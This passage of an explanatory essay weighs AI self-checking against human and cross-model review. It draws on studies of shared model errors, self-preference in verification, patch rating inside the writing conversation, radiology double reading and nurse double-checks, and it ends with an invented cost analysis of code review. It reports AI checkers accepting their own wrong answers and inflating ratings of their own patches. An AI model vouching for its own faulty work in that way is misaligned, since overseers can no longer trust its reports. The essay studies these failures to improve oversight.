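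Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The paper's figures on pairs of programs imply that 16 of the other 21 failed on exactly the same inputs, apparently 419 in all. The most common mistake was calculating the circle through three points when the specification referred to the smallest circle that contains them, which can be different.

Using a different company's product did little to prevent identical failures. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 65% of pairs written by the same agent had identical failures, compared with 55% of pairs written by different agents. These percentages come from a single specification and largely reflect one geometric mistake, so they may not apply to other tasks.

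Ron and colleagues stress that voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for three voting together. But one program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173, so most of the apparent gain came from outvoting it.

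### Different models, same wrong answers

A checker that solves the task again and compares answers misses an error only when it gives the same wrong answer as the author. Suppose the checker is also wrong on half of the tasks the author got wrong. If both choose at random among three wrong answers whenever they are both wrong, the checker misses about 17% of the author's errors. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the tasks both get wrong, it misses 30%.

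In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

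Models from the same company agreed more in both datasets. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

Part of this pattern could come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer appear to share an error. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Still, Kim and colleagues show that the agreement affects checking. When they used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers they shared with the grader counted as correct.

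Stronger models don't always have more errors in common, however. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and compared which tests each program failed. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is

*F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T*

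so two programs that fail four and three out of ten tests should share 1.2 failures on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this formula predicts. Programs by the same model overlapped most. Stronger models overlapped less with other models than weaker ones did, although their own programs still failed together.

Kim and colleagues looked at whether two models give the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at whether two programs fail the same tests, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Nogueira and colleagues also left out problems that were very easy or very hard for the models. A team can't infer from a model's general ability how well it will catch another model's errors.

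Even very different kinds of AI can share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, at grading work such as essays and chatbot replies. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The study counted disagreement with human ratings as error, so some of these errors may reflect a different grading convention rather than a mistake.

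### Accepting one's own wrong answers

Shared errors between models don't show whether a model checks its own work less accurately than it checks other models' work. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had given each answer.

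Some models accept almost any answer, and some write unusually convincing wrong answers. Every model judged every other, so the researchers could adjust for both. They then estimated how much the odds of acceptance (the number accepted divided by the number rejected) rose when a model judged its own wrong answer. The six odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, and all were statistically significant.

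An odds ratio alone doesn't determine the miss rate, which also depends on how often the checker accepts the other models' wrong answers.

| Other models' wrong answers accepted | Own wrong answers accepted, with an odds ratio of 2.32 | With an odds ratio of 8.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 79% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% |

A checker that misses 30% of other models' errors would therefore miss somewhere between half and four fifths of its own.

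This need not mean that the models favour their own work. A model's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include questions it could have answered. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing their first answer, the models repeated the error, or gave a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases. Some repetition is inevitable on yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, but the result suggests that models often misread the image in the same way on a second attempt.

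All six were small models with downloadable weights, and they were poor checkers in general. They accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, and almost half of all their verdicts were wrong. The odds ratios may not apply to the strongest current models or to other kinds of work. The study also had no human checkers, so it can't show whether a radiologist would have caught more of the errors.

### Better authors make errors that are harder to catch

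When an AI makes fewer mistakes, those that remain can be harder to find, so self-checking may not become safer. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judged each other's solutions. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B.

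The checker and the stronger author in that example are both Qwen models, so some of the rise could come from similar training. However, nearly all the checkers did worse on stronger models' errors. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument, which makes the solution look right.

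This could cancel out the benefit of a better author. If the weak model got 20% of tasks wrong and the checker missed 32% of those errors, 6.4% of tasks would have an undetected error. If the stronger model got 8% wrong but the checker missed 83% of those errors, the figure would be 6.6%. A team may upgrade the checker at the same time, so it should measure the new pair instead of assuming the result will be better or worse.

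### How often two radiologists miss the same cancer

Human authors and checkers also have correlated failures, and double reading in breast screening can be used to measure them. *Screening-detected breast cancers* covers 1,033,870 examinations, each read independently by two radiologists. Screening found 5,611 cancers, and in 1,326 of these cases (23.6%) only one reader had flagged the examination.

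An estimate of shared misses must also count interval cancers. In the study, 117 interval cancers followed a decision at the consensus meeting not to recall the woman, and these were 6.5% of all interval cancers. That implies a total of about 1,800, of which roughly 1,683 had no flag from either reader.

If only one reader flagged each of the 117, an average reader missed 32% of all the cancers. But of the cancers that one reader missed, the other also missed 70%. Not all interval cancers result from reading errors, so the next table also shows the result of counting only a quarter of the unflagged ones, in line with the 20–30% that Lång and colleagues cite.

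| Unflagged interval cancers counted | One reader's overall miss rate | Miss rate on cancers the other reader missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | 70% |
| A quarter | 19% | 37% |

On either count, a radiologist was about twice as likely to miss a cancer if a colleague had missed it.

In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, the average radiologist missed 27 of the 115 cancers found. The other radiologist missed 10 of those 27 (37%), while the AI missed about 5 (19%). The AI flagged more examinations than the average radiologist, which accounts for some of its advantage. Even so, the AI seems to have complemented a radiologist well, though this doesn't mean it would be as good at checking another copy of itself.

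Braz and colleagues' figures on code review can be used to estimate how much reviewers' misses would overlap if the only cause were that some vulnerabilities are harder to spot than others. With equal numbers of the two vulnerabilities they studied, a reviewer would miss 57% overall but 65% of those that another reviewer had missed. Any other blind spots that reviewers share would raise the 65%.

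AI self-checking therefore shouldn't have to meet a standard of independence that pairs of people don't meet. But the failures that two people share are the wrong baseline when the author is an AI.

### Testing both checkers on the AI's errors

The fair comparison is between the AI checker's and the human reviewer's miss rates on the same AI-made errors. Suppose a copy of the author model misses 20% of the errors people make and 50% of the model's own, while typical reviewers miss 30% of people's errors. If the reviewers miss 40% of the model's errors, they are the better checkers of its work. If they miss 60%, perhaps because the model's mistakes look so plausible, the copy is better, even though it misses more of the model's errors than of people's.

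An organisation can measure both rates as follows:

1. Take a random sample of the AI's work before anyone, including the AI, has checked it.
2. Find out which items are faulty by a method that depends on neither checker, such as thorough tests or a panel of specialists. Another copy of the model should not decide.
3. Give all the faulty items and a sample of the sound ones to both checkers, under the conditions they would have at work.
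4. Divide each checker's misses by the number of faulty items. Compare false alarms as well.

If people approved the code before release, testing only on faults found afterwards makes human review look worse than it is, just as counting only interval cancers does for radiologists. If the agent reviews and corrects its work before submitting it, testing only on the faults that remain would be unfair to the AI, because those are the ones its self-checking missed.

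A team could collect errors that the author model made on real tasks and plant those in later work instead of invented faults, with the same precautions.

### How many errors the comparison needs

With 100 of the AI's errors and a conditional miss rate of 46%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 percentage points either way. With 400 errors, it extends about 5. Comparing two checkers on the same errors requires the paired test described earlier. With the same 40% disagreement as in that example, the numbers needed for an 80% chance of confirming a true difference are:

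| Difference between conditional miss rates | Errors needed | Items to examine if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 76 | about 1,500 |
| 10 points | about 310 | about 6,200 |

Examining thousands of items thoroughly takes a lot of work. A team can reduce the work by sampling more of the hard tasks, where errors are more common, but it must then weight the results. In the example based on Eckhardt and Lee's model, the checker misses 50% of the author's errors on hard tasks and 2% on easy ones. Since 74% of the author's errors are on hard tasks, the weighted rate is 37%. A team that sampled only hard tasks and forgot the weighting would report 50%.

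Running the AI checker ten times on 30 errors produces 300 verdicts and shows how consistent the checker is, but it doesn't replace finding more errors. If those 30 happen to be unusually easy, all ten runs will make the checker look better than it is.

Some work must be so reliable that no practical sample is large enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures where software must be extremely reliable. If a process can tolerate only one undetected error in a billion tasks, testing a checker on a few hundred errors can show that it is bad but can't prove that it is good enough.

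Each result applies only to the author and checker that the team tested together. If the team replaces the checker, it can test the new one on the errors it has already collected, but if it replaces the author, it needs a new set of errors because the new author may make different mistakes.

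## Making the second check more independent

A team whose AI checker misses too many of the author's errors can try making the AI check more independent before going back to human review. Each form of AI checking has a rough human counterpart, which the team can use to guess how much a change might help.

| AI check | Human counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| A follow-up question in the same conversation | An author re-reading at once | A tired author may skim, while a model processes the whole text again |
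| A fresh session of the same model | An author re-reading after a break | The author still remembers the requirements, while a fresh session has only what someone gives it |
| A different model | A colleague | A colleague knows the project and can question the author, and two models may have learned from much the same text |
| Tests or tools | A measuring instrument | Someone else has usually calibrated the instrument, but the author model may have written the test |

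### Leaving the conversation

Khullar and colleagues measured how much worse models judge code in the conversation that produced it than in a fresh one. They had models write patches for real issues from GitHub projects and used the projects' own tests to determine whether each patch was correct. The models then rated each patch's correctness in the same reply, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a fresh context.

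They scored the ratings by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means the ratings separate the two groups perfectly, and random ratings would score 0.5.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Estimated miss rate at a 10% false-alarm rate |
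|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 2% |
| Follow-up question | 0.92 | 24% |
| Same reply | 0.89 | 33% |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the ratings of working and faulty patches follow bell curves of equal width. It shows that the fall from 0.99 to 0.89 is much larger than it looks. Most of it came from faulty patches, which the model rated too highly when it had just written them.

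Developers typically test a checker on a fixed set of patches, inserting each into the conversation as if the model had written it. This would hide the problem. When Khullar and colleagues did this with another model's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both self-checking formats, as good as in a fresh context. Ratings were inflated mainly when the model had actually written the patch. A developer relying on the fixed set would therefore approve a set-up that works much less well in deployment, and might also choose too lenient a threshold for flagging patches. A sound test has the model write new patches and check them under the same conditions as in deployment.

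The fresh-context result is far better than the results from models that judged their own answers about medical images, so a team shouldn't expect 0.99 on its own work. The benefit of using a fresh session also varies. Song planted 150 errors in 30 Korean-language pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten each of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Fresh sessions of the same model had an average F1 score of 0.286, compared with 0.271 for reviews in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the fresh sessions didn't receive the original request, which may have reduced the benefit. A second review in the original conversation didn't help either, scoring only 0.217.

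### What a fresh session lacks

Checking outside the original conversation removes the author's reasoning, but it can also remove facts the checker needs. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents and wrote a conversation to go with each one. In one conversation, the developer asked for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design said five minutes, and nothing in the design itself shows that this is wrong.

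| Planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed decision left out of the design | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| A conflict with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| A defect visible in the design itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% figure results from the study's design, because its author, Farrag, discarded any conflict that a reviewer could spot without the conversation. The result for omitted decisions is more informative, since only some omissions leave a visible gap.

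In Farrag's experiment, the conversation did no measurable harm on the visible defects. This need not contradict Khullar and colleagues, because Farrag's reviewers were all fresh sessions that had not written the designs. The prompt only presented the conversation as their own. The experiment therefore measures the value of the information in a conversation, not the effect of having produced the work. A sensible compromise is to give a fresh session the requirements and a list of agreed decisions without the author's arguments. Farrag suggests such a record but did not test one.

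The information a checker is given can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three AI checkers whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On one benchmark, all three had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is chance) between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source material, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

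In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't provide an answer. A checker that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Giving the checker more material can make it less accurate. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its sensitivity, while placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered sensitivity by 2 to 5 points. In news summarisation, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision gained from the source, probably because a good summary can differ from the reference and the checker then flags the difference as an error. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

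Kumar and colleagues, who work for the company Hosho, wrote down 83 predictions before their experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the standard they had set, so their measured results are more useful than their theory.

### Bringing in a different model

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how models check their own solutions, those of related models and those of unrelated models. The study tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including school mathematics, Sudoku and science questions.

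Their measure, verifier gain, applies to a system in which the author keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose an author gets 60% of answers right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right and 16 wrong, so 77% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If the checker shares the author's blind spots and accepts 70% of the wrong answers instead, only 66% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 6 points.

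The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own solutions, larger when they checked solutions from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked solutions from other families. The more a checker's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from self-checking. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families.

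Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because the gain from checking can't exceed the error rate of the model that wrote the answers. A model that gets 90% of answers right can gain at most 10 points by checking itself, but checking a weak model from another family might produce a far larger gain. Zhou and colleagues also found that weak models' errors are easier to spot. The averages therefore don't show how much of the advantage comes from the checker being different. All the models had downloadable weights and at most 72 billion parameters, so the sizes of the gains may not apply to today's strongest models.

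Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but confirming a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as supplying it. For factual work, giving the checker a source may help more than using a different model.

Song also tested pairs of reviews on the 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the author model found 56 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two fresh sessions of the author model (p = 0.006).

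The two models still missed many of the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of the errors overall, but 69% of those the author model had missed. Song's experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a gap that could be chance.

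There are other reasons for caution. Song, the only author, excluded 14 failed calls and one set of self-reviews of uncertain origin from the analysis. The 56.7% was the highest result among several pairings of the same kind, the lowest of which was 44.7%, while pairs of same-model reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. A program identified which errors each review had found, partly by matching words against Korean descriptions. Since 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the main comparison were in English, the program may have undercounted the errors that model found.

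### Tests and tools

A tool can be more independent than any model, but only for the property it measures. Kumar and colleagues built a checker around a small model that only decides whether one statement follows from another. Given the source, it found 92.7% of the errors in answers based on retrieved text and raised a quarter fewer false alarms than a large language model, which found 91.5%. On summaries, which paraphrase their sources, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, little better than guessing.

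The difference between a real measurement and an uninformed opinion grows when the author acts on the feedback. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise texts that had to meet explicit requirements.

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| No revision | 84% |
| Comments from an AI checker that had not seen the task | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| An accurate list of the unmet requirements | 90% |

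The uninformed checker left the text worse than having no checker, and further rounds of its comments made it worse still. In an exploratory test, a checker that saw the user's request without the requirements did nearly as much damage. Few organisations would hide the whole task from a checker, but they could easily leave out the requirements if the company's rules are in a separate set of instructions that the checker never receives.

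### How nurses' double-checks lose their independence

People's second checks are often less independent than they appear. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. They distinguished independent double-checks from "primed" ones, in which the first nurse tells the second something that could influence the check, such as the dose.

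| Double-checks on the 3,563 doses that required one | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

For these doses, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the data are compatible with either a useful reduction in errors or a small increase. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

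The study is evidence that primed checks achieve little, but it included only 36 independent checks, far too few to test whether those do better. When double-checking was optional, the doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29% lower odds of an error. Those nurses may have had more time or been more careful, so the check itself may not explain the difference. The wider evidence is also thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies, ten of them observational, and their quality varied considerably.

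*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* draws on observations and interviews in children's wards to describe why checks become primed. Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, but the wards were short of staff and time, and many medicines were familiar. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A team that requires two approvals for every software change could create the same habit.

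*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, another systematic review, recommends that the second nurse check the prepared dose against the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. Similarly, an AI checker can be given the original request and the finished work, but not the author's explanation of why the work is correct or any earlier verdict. It can compare its findings with the explanation and verdict later.

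### Hiding the first radiologist's decision

Breast screening offers a more direct comparison, because some centres show the second radiologist the first one's decision and others hide it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed data on 1.1 million women in England. For women at their first screening, the second reader agreed with the first reader's decision to recall 74.7% of the time when it was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. When the first reader had decided not to recall the woman, the second recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. Second readers therefore seem to have copied some of the first readers' decisions to recall, but not their decisions against recall.

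Sensitivity was almost the same whether the second reader could see the first reader's decision (82.6%) or not (82.4%). But centres that hid the decision recalled fewer women, and a higher proportion of those recalled had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%). This makes sense because a disagreement leads to arbitration, which can stop an unnecessary recall, whereas a recall that the second reader copies from the first often avoids arbitration. The centres may also have differed in other ways, since even the first readers recalled fewer women at centres that hid their decisions.

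Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study in a programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Sensitivity was 83% when the first reader's decision was hidden from the second and 76% when it was visible. So the benefit of independence depends partly on what happens when checkers disagree. For AI self-checking, the English result suggests that the author's implied all-clear might not sway a checker much, but the Dutch result is still a reason to withhold the author's opinion.

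### Second readers after an AI

If a person reviews the output of an AI check, the result also depends on how people respond to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. The second readers saw the marks that an AI or one of five other radiologists had made. The researchers randomly chose whether the first reader for each case was the AI or a radiologist, and whether to tell the second reader which it was.

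When the second readers knew, they corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they didn't (p = 0.029). They were also more willing to overrule the AI. After controlling for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI as when it was a radiologist, mostly because the second readers removed the AI's false alarms.

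This scepticism led the second readers to dismiss 13 correct flags from the AI, while they dismissed none from the radiologists. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. Sossavi and colleagues attribute the difference to the AI's higher false-alarm rate. However, the final decisions also caught fewer cancers when the AI read first (85.2% against 90.7%), even though the AI alone had caught about as many as the radiologists. The dismissed flags probably account for some of that loss.

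Seeing the first reader's marks may also have limited what the second readers found. First readers missed a cancer in 52 readings, and second readers caught it in only 20 of them. But those cancers may have been hard to see anyway, and the study had no group of second readers who worked without the marks. It also used an unusually high share of cancers, which can make readers more alert. Hera-MI, which makes the AI, is one of the institutions behind the study.

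Radiologists showed similar scepticism in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which an AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, radiologists at the consensus meeting recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist.

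For every 1,000 such flags, about 10 cancers were found among women flagged by the AI and about 5 among women flagged by the radiologist, even though the meeting recalled only a third as many of the AI-flagged women as of the radiologist-flagged women. This suggests that the meeting should have recalled more of the women the AI flagged. Follow-up would show how many cancers the meeting wrongly dismissed.

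### What each step buys and costs

A fresh session is usually the improvement that takes the fewest resources. Asking a follow-up question takes even fewer, because the AI service can reuse its processing of the conversation. But a fresh session involves little more than gathering the requirements and reading the work again, and in Khullar and colleagues' test it removed most of the errors in ranking.

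Adding stages to a review doesn't necessarily make it more independent. Farrag also tested a review tool from Google that runs five stages in fresh sessions and combines their findings. It took about 9 minutes per document and found 44.9% of the planted defects, while a single fresh review by the same model took under 2 minutes and found 50.4%. Combining three single reviews raised the figure to 54.4% and still took less time than the five stages, but it gave the developer about 69 findings to read.

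A different model has different gaps in its knowledge, so it can catch errors that the first model misses, but it can also raise false alarms. Song estimates that 9.4% of the other models' false alarms came from their own outdated or missing knowledge, as when a model claimed that a real tool didn't exist. An organisation may also have to send confidential work to a second company.

Tests cost the most to prepare but little to run again.

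An independent person is slow and expensive, and each extra problem they find comes with more false alarms than the first checker's findings did. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018). The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers, or about one for every 5 recalls. The second readers, who couldn't see those decisions, recalled 612 more women and found another 82 cancers, or one for every 7 or 8 recalls.

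### When a weaker checker makes things worse

Checking with a different model can do harm if that model is weaker than the one that wrote the work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer read it without running it, then returned it either unchanged or corrected.

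| Author | Reviewer | Programs that worked | Faulty programs fixed | Working programs broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 |

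GPT-5.5 fixed as many of Claude's faulty programs as Claude did, but it broke four times as many working ones. In one case it replaced a sound method with one that failed. The more independent reviewer was therefore worse than both self-checking and no review.

Whether this kind of review helps depends on the author's error rate as well as the reviewer's skill. If the author gets a share *p* of the work wrong, and the reviewer fixes a share *f* of the faulty items and breaks a share *b* of the sound ones, the review helps only if

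*p* × *f* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

Claude's programs included 10 faulty ones and 106 sound ones, so to do more good than harm, a reviewer had to fix faulty programs at more than 10.6 times the rate at which it broke sound ones. GPT-5.5 fixed 30% of the faulty programs and broke 12% of the sound ones, a ratio of about 2.4. With GPT-5.5 as the author, the ratio only had to exceed 2.5, which both reviewers easily managed. As authors improve, a reviewer that rewrites their work has to be more careful not to break sound work.

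Using Claude as the author with no reviewer gave the best result and cost about half as much as having Claude review GPT-5.5's programs. A team with a limited budget should therefore consider a better author before paying for a more independent checker.

These results come from one pair of models on self-contained problems, and newer models may behave differently. The harm from GPT-5.5's reviews was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests). In one of the fixes, Claude caught no real error and only removed formatting marks that had kept the test system from reading the program. Xiang and colleagues suggest telling the reviewer to decide first whether a change is needed, which might prevent some harmful rewrites.

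A reviewer that only reports faults can't damage the work directly, but a weak one can still be a poor replacement for the author model reviewing in a fresh session. In Song's experiment, the cheapest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 20–24% of the planted errors per review, while a fresh session of the author model found 27%. Gemini's mistakes may have been more independent of the author model's, but it caught too few of the planted errors for that to help.

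A weaker model can still be worth adding as a second checker. Suppose a fresh session of the author model misses 50% of the author's errors and a weaker model misses 55%. If their misses are unrelated, only 27.5% of the errors get past both. Adding a second fresh session instead would let 40% through if it misses 80% of what the first one missed. So although the weaker model would be worse as the only checker, it is the better one to add, provided the team can handle its false alarms.

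## A worked decision about code review and how to audit it

Suppose a company's coding agent writes 10,000 changes a year, and a developer reviews each one before release. The company is thinking of replacing that review with AI self-checking, in which a fresh session of the agent's model reads every change. The company and its figures are invented.

Of the 10,000 changes, 600 are faulty. Before testing any checkers, the company sorted the faults into three types and set a cost for each. It then tested typical reviewers, experts and the AI on the agent's real errors. It also tested the AI on errors planted in other authors' work.

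| | Logic faults | Misread requirements | Security faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults per year | 450 | 120 | 30 |
| Cost of each missed fault | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| Typical reviewer's miss rate | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Expert's miss rate | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| AI's miss rate on other authors' planted errors | 20% | 65% | 40% |
| AI's miss rate on the agent's own errors | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Typical reviewers miss 225 logic faults, 36 misread requirements and 18 security faults, or 279 in all. Multiplying each number by its cost gives a harm of 225 + 180 + 720 = 1,125. The same calculation for the other rows gives these totals:

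| Checker | Faults that get through | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Typical reviewer | 279 | 1,125 |
| Expert | 159 | 465 |
| AI, judged by other authors' planted errors | 180 | 960 |
| AI, judged by the agent's own errors | 249 | 1,335 |

An evaluator who tested the AI only on planted errors would probably drop the human review, because the AI appears to let through 35% fewer faults than typical reviewers and do 15% less harm. The same AI does more than twice as much harm as the experts. But no expert reviews these changes now, so that comparison doesn't show whether the company can drop its developers' review.

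The AI would have to catch the agent's own errors, and on those it still lets fewer faults through than typical reviewers do, but the faults it misses do 19% more harm in total. It catches 90 more logic faults, which saves 90 units of harm, but misses 60 more misread requirements, which adds 300. The company should therefore not replace its reviewers with AI self-checking alone. These totals leave out false alarms, which a real company would also have to count.

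### Keeping people on the riskier changes

The AI is better than the developers at finding logic faults, so the company could drop human review where those are the main risk. The AI would check every change, and developers would also review any that touch requirements or security. A misread requirement or security fault would then get through only if both the AI and the developers missed it.

If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 24% of the misread requirements (80% of 30%) and 36% of the security faults (60% of 60%). The company tests both on the same errors and finds joint miss rates of 28% and 45%. The harm is

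450 × 30% × 1 + 120 × 28% × 5 + 30 × 45% × 40 = 135 + 168 + 540 = 843

which is 25% less than under the current review. About 182 faults get through, including 13 or 14 security faults.

This result assumes that every change with a misread requirement or security fault reaches a developer. If only a share *s* of them do, the AI alone checks the rest, and the harm is

1,335 − 492*s*

At 90%, the harm is 892. The mixed arrangement does less harm than the current review as long as *s* is above about 43%.

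Security changes are probably easier to route than misread requirements. A program can recognise code that handles passwords, but a misread requirement may be in ordinary code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how the web hosting company Vercel uses an AI model to label each change as high or low risk. The model flags 92% of security changes and 93% of those that affect data integrity. If it finds no evidence of risk in the code, it labels the change as low risk, so it could easily let a misread requirement through.

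Suppose the invented company's classifier catches 92% of the changes with security faults but only half of those with misread requirements. The mixed arrangement's harm is then 1,013, still below the current review's 1,125. If the classifier catches none of the changes with misread requirements, the harm rises to 1,169, which is worse than the current review.

Even if the AI and the developers had the same blind spots, their joint miss rate couldn't exceed the developers' own. With perfect routing, the harm would therefore be at most 1,035. But that limit holds only if developers review as carefully as before. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz identifies a new risk that developers will rely too much on OpenAI's AI reviewer, which checks all of the company's internal pull requests.

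The company could also send security changes to experts. Since experts miss 20% of security faults, at most 6 a year would get past both them and the AI, and the total harm would be at most 543. If the company had set an absolute limit of ten security faults a year, this and having experts review everything would be the only arrangements here to meet it.

### Which inputs matter

The costs are estimates, so the company should check whether a different estimate would change the decision. The table varies two of the costs, one at a time.

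| | Harm with typical reviewers | Harm with AI alone | Harm with the mixed arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 1,125 | 1,335 | 843 |
| Security fault costs 10 | 585 | 795 | 438 |
| Security fault costs 160 | 3,285 | 3,495 | 2,463 |
| Misread requirement costs 1 | 981 | 951 | 709 |
| Misread requirement costs 10 | 1,305 | 1,815 | 1,011 |

The harm assigned to a security fault doesn't affect the choice between typical reviewers and the AI alone, because both miss 60% of these faults. The AI alone leads to 210 more units of harm than typical reviewers, whether a security fault counts as 10 units or 160.

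If a misread requirement costs less than 1.5, the AI alone does less harm than typical reviewers, so the company should check what past misunderstandings cost it before relying on the figure of 5. It could also try to improve the AI, for instance by giving it the customer's original request. The AI would match the reviewers if it missed 45% of misread requirements instead of 80%.

The mixed arrangement does the least harm in every row, so uncertainty about these two costs is no reason to reject it.

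### Evidence from companies that skip some human reviews

Many developers already work under a version of the mixed arrangement. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 50% reported requiring additional human review for high-risk changes. A few companies have published results for changes that no person reviewed.

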